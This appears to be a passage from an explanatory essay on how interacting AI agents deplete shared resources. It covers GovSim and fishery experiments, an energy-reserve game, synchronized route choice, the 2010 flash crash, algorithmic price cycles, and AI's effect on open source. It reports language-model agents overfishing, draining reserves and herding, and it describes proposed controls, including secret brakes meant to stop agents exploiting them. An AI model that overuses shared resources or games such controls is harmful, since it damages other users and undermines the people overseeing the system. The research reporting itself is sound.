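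The orchard refilled at the start of every game, so the harvest fell and recovered because of what the agents had learned. They learned to keep others out rather than to hold back themselves. For both reasons, this is not the cycle of restraint and overuse, although a graph of the harvest would look like one turn of it.

### Language models in charge of a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a set of resource games for language models. In one, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population never recovers.

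The agents can each take 10 tons a month forever. If they each take 11, the lake holds 90 tons at the start of the second month, 70 at the start of the third and 30 at the start of the fourth, and they empty it during that month.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake, a pasture and a river, all with the same arithmetic. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for twelve months in 53.3 percent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 percent, and most models never did. Discussion reduced overuse by 21 percent, and the resource lasted longer when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Adding a greedy newcomer after three months cut GPT-4o's success rate to 33.3 percent.

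Newer models sustain a shared resource for longer. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the fishery with eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The average run lasted about ten of the twelve rounds, whereas more than half of the models in the 2024 results averaged under two months. The success rates are harder to compare, because Piatti and colleagues averaged over three resources and their models did best on the fishery.

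In Rehm's game, each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. Every agent survived to the end in 52.5 percent of runs, and in 75 percent when agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them. The improvement is only suggestive, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons.

The laws helped very little when the lake could not feed everyone. In the hardest version, its capacity shrank until the sustainable catch was 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. No group avoided starvation without laws, and 2.5 percent did with them. Giving the group 100 units of savings raised the success rate to 27.5 percent, as did letting the models reason for longer. The agents often proposed removing a member but nearly always voted against it. When Rehm replayed one such law with different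 wording, it passed 8 percent of the time if the preview named the agent who would have to leave at once, and 55 percent if the removal would come only in a later crisis.

In both studies, the agents worked from prompts and notes and were not trained during play. The fish stock either lasted or collapsed, and the reported results show no repeated cycles. The theory would predict this, because a bigger catch always gives an agent a larger reward in the current month, however few fish are left.

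### An energy reserve that slowly runs out

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests a milder shortage. Four copies of one model each manage a separate electricity supply. Each has 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare by day and needs 10 at night, so together they are short by 11 kilowatt-hours a night, which they can take from a shared reserve. Like a fish stock, the reserve renews itself fastest when it is half full. Each agent is told to keep its own supply going and that heavy use can reduce what the reserve will hold later.

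The experiment varied how fast the reserve could renew itself. The last column shows how far it was, on average, below the half-full level, across groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3:

| Fastest renewal per round (kWh) | Combined need (kWh) | Average shortfall in the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 11 | 0% |
| 11.00 | 11 | 0 to 0.5% |
| 10.00 | 11 | 13 to 36% |
| 9.17 | 11 | 39 to 58% |

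At the slowest renewal rate, the agents emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, usually between rounds 14 and 20 of 24, and it did not recover. The reserve could have kept up if each agent had cut its use slightly at the start, by about half a kilowatt-hour a night.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain the collapse. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish players would preserve the reserve if they valued the next round at 95 percent of the current one, but would drain it at 90 percent. The models' results were close to those of players who valued the next round at 90 to 92 percent. This doesn't show that the models were impatient, because agents that misunderstood how the reserve renews itself could produce the same pattern.

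These agents didn't learn during play either. They saw the current state of the reserve but no record of past withdrawals, and they couldn't talk to one another. More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 46 to 10 percent but did not help GPT or Grok.

### When every agent moves at once

Agents built on the same model tend to react alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two identical roads every day. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone uses it, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. All agents could see their own last five journeys, and some groups received a daily message as well:

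| Daily message | What the group did | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| none | almost everyone changed road every day | 96 minutes |
| yesterday's time on both roads | smaller swings | 71 minutes |
| which road was less crowded | stayed near an even split | 64 minutes |
| the same, with a warning that others may switch to it | about 96% stayed on one road | 95 minutes |

Without a message, the agents behaved like the farmers who plant by last year's price. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. All 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so the next day 48 agents were on the road that had been faster.

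The warning stopped the swings but left 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, which was almost as bad. An agent that switched alone from the crowded road would have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26. Hardly any did, even after 100 rounds, apparently because each expected the others to switch.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also moved towards the crowded road after the warning, but they didn't lock onto it. The original GPT model didn't lock onto it either when it was allowed to reason. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, locked onto one road at its default reasoning setting, even without the warning.

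Human groups averaged 62 minutes with or without the warning, possibly because some people consistently followed the messages while others consistently did the opposite. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

One remedy was to give the warning to only some of the agents. In groups of 20, the average journey took 71 minutes when no agents received it, 95 when all of them did, and 65 when only five did.

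The wording of a situation can affect how agents behave, even when the model and the situation stay the same. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle and let them move after reading where the others were. GPT agents gathered at the same place in all 12 runs when they read a six-number summary, and in none when they read a more detailed table. Claude agents showed the opposite pattern when each step moved them further. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this difference.

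Using different models doesn't always prevent crowding. In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents using small, old language models decide each round whether to use a service with limited room. The agents learn during play by adjusting how far they trust their own forecasts, but the models themselves stay fixed. When the service had room for only one agent, agents in a version that also let them form groups overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds. If each agent had instead tried to use it with a probability of one in seven, they would have overloaded it in about 26 percent of rounds. When there was room for five or six, diverse agents that learned almost never overloaded it.

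The random benchmark has an advantage because its probability is set to match the capacity, which the agents don't know. But *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) also found that language-model agents often did worse than coin flips, and that more capable agents caused more overloads.

Roads and services of this kind start each round empty, so these experiments show how agents synchronise but not how they run down a stock. In a supply chain, the stock is the goods in each warehouse. Small changes in customer demand typically become larger swings in orders further up the chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that groups of identical language-model agents reproduce this effect, though their orders vary much less than people's.

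### Common signals and little time to react

Hammond and colleagues use the term "destabilising dynamics" for feedback loops, cycles, chaos and sudden shifts among agents that adapt to one another. They attribute these dynamics partly to similarity between agents. If 1,000 traders each decide by an independent coin flip whether to sell, the number who sell will almost always be between 450 and 550. If they all use the same model and react to the same news, the number who sell could be close to 0 or 1,000, even if the traders don't communicate.

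Competition favours trading programs that act faster than their human supervisors, so a feedback loop can cause damage before anyone steps in.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that different organisations deploy in a shared environment. Each agent's action can become part of a signal, such as a price or a rating, that the next agent reads. No organisation can inspect or stop all the agents. Companies may not know that their agents rely on the same model. A company whose agents hold back may also lose out to those whose agents don't.

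The road experiments show the effect of a common signal, but only in a simple game. Larger failures remain predictions. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos among the most advanced AI systems. *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls crashes and crowded strategies among language-model traders plausible. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes herding in energy and financial markets as a possible self-reinforcing loop.

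Hammond and colleagues suggest compulsory pauses, staggered model updates and limits on how many agents can interact. Pauses slow the agents relative to the stock, which gives it time to refill, while staggered updates mainly keep the agents from all changing at once. Reid and colleagues add automatic brakes that slow or stop all use of a resource when total use passes a threshold, which they recommend keeping secret so that agents can't exploit it.

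### The flash crash of 2010

The best-known real case happened on 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The shared resource was liquidity, the supply of standing offers that lets people trade without moving the price much. Traders add to it by posting offers and use it up by accepting them.

The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in a joint report later that year. An investment fund had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts on the future value of the market. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. The crash then developed in four steps:

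1. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another, which raised the volume.
2. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the same contracts were just changing hands repeatedly.
3. As the price fell, other traders withdrew. Offers to buy these futures dropped to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.
4. An automatic rule stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

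This was reinforcing feedback, because falling prices drove away the buyers who could have slowed the fall. Unlike an extinct fish stock, liquidity can return in seconds if traders choose to post new offers. The market collapsed and recovered once, without cycling.

The fast programs probably didn't cause the crash, but they did contribute to it by exploiting temporary imbalances, according to later studies cited by Hammond and colleagues. The crash is an example of what fast automated trading can do, but it happened long before today's language models, so it isn't evidence of what AI agents have done.

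### Price cycles among algorithms

Pricing programs can produce more regular swings. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $5, and take turns changing their prices. At $10, each shop can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other, so the price gradually falls. Near $5, undercutting gains almost nothing, so one shop goes back to $10. The other follows at just under $10, and the process starts again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle. The feedback is reversing, as in the oscillating tragedy of the commons, but it depends on the rival's current price instead of the stock.

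Timo Klein showed in 2021 that reinforcement learners can discover such cycles during play, without being told to cooperate. In his simulations, two sellers took turns setting prices. They often settled on a fixed high price when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices available, they cycled more often, and average prices were above the competitive level.

Hammond and colleagues mention a related problem in online auctions. Some auctions are designed so that bidders do best by bidding what an item is worth to them, but programs that keep adjusting their bids may never settle on bidding that amount. These results come from models and simulations. A sawtooth pattern in real prices is weak evidence that algorithms are responsible, because petrol prices in several countries showed the same pattern when people still set them.

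### Open-source software and the open web

Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change, and copying it doesn't use it up, but its maintainers can lose their reason to maintain it. Many maintainers earn money or recognition when people read their documentation, report problems and ask questions in public. A programmer who lets an AI agent choose and assemble the software may never visit the project's website.

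*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models developers who share a project only if the private return covers the cost of packaging and maintaining it. Suppose a project has 100 users who each bring its maintainer $1. If AI doubles the number of users but 70 percent of them now use the project only through an agent and bring in nothing, the maintainer's income falls from $100 to $60. Fewer projects are then worth sharing, and new software becomes more expensive to build because there is less to build on. In the model, this loss can outweigh the productivity gain from AI and leave users worse off. The system settles at a lower level and doesn't cycle.

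Part of the mechanism has already appeared in data. Koren and colleagues cite a study in which access to ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, by about 25 percent within six months. The creator of Tailwind, a popular tool for designing web pages, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80 percent, although Tailwind had more users than ever. One company's figures can't show how much of the lost revenue was due to the lost visits, since AI tools can also produce the kind of page designs that Tailwind sells.

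The predicted decline in the supply of open-source software is much less certain. When the model assumes that only professional developers use AI, software becomes easier to write, maintainers keep their audience, and the supply grows. Koren and colleagues also cite an analysis of 170,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI adoption was associated with a 3.6 percent rise in code contributions per quarter. AI agents now produce shared tools too. Reid and colleagues report that signs of AI authorship on servers that offer tools to AI agents rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later. These increases are evidence against simple depletion, although the new code may not be maintained.

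Website owners can respond by shutting AI systems out. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the instructions that about 14,000 web domains publish for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. These domains supply text to widely used collections of training data. In a single year, owners put off limits about 5 percent of all the text in one large collection, and more than 28 percent of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. People could still read most of these pages, and a crawler can ignore the instructions. The restrictions show that owners have become less willing to supply AI developers, but not that they have stopped writing for people.
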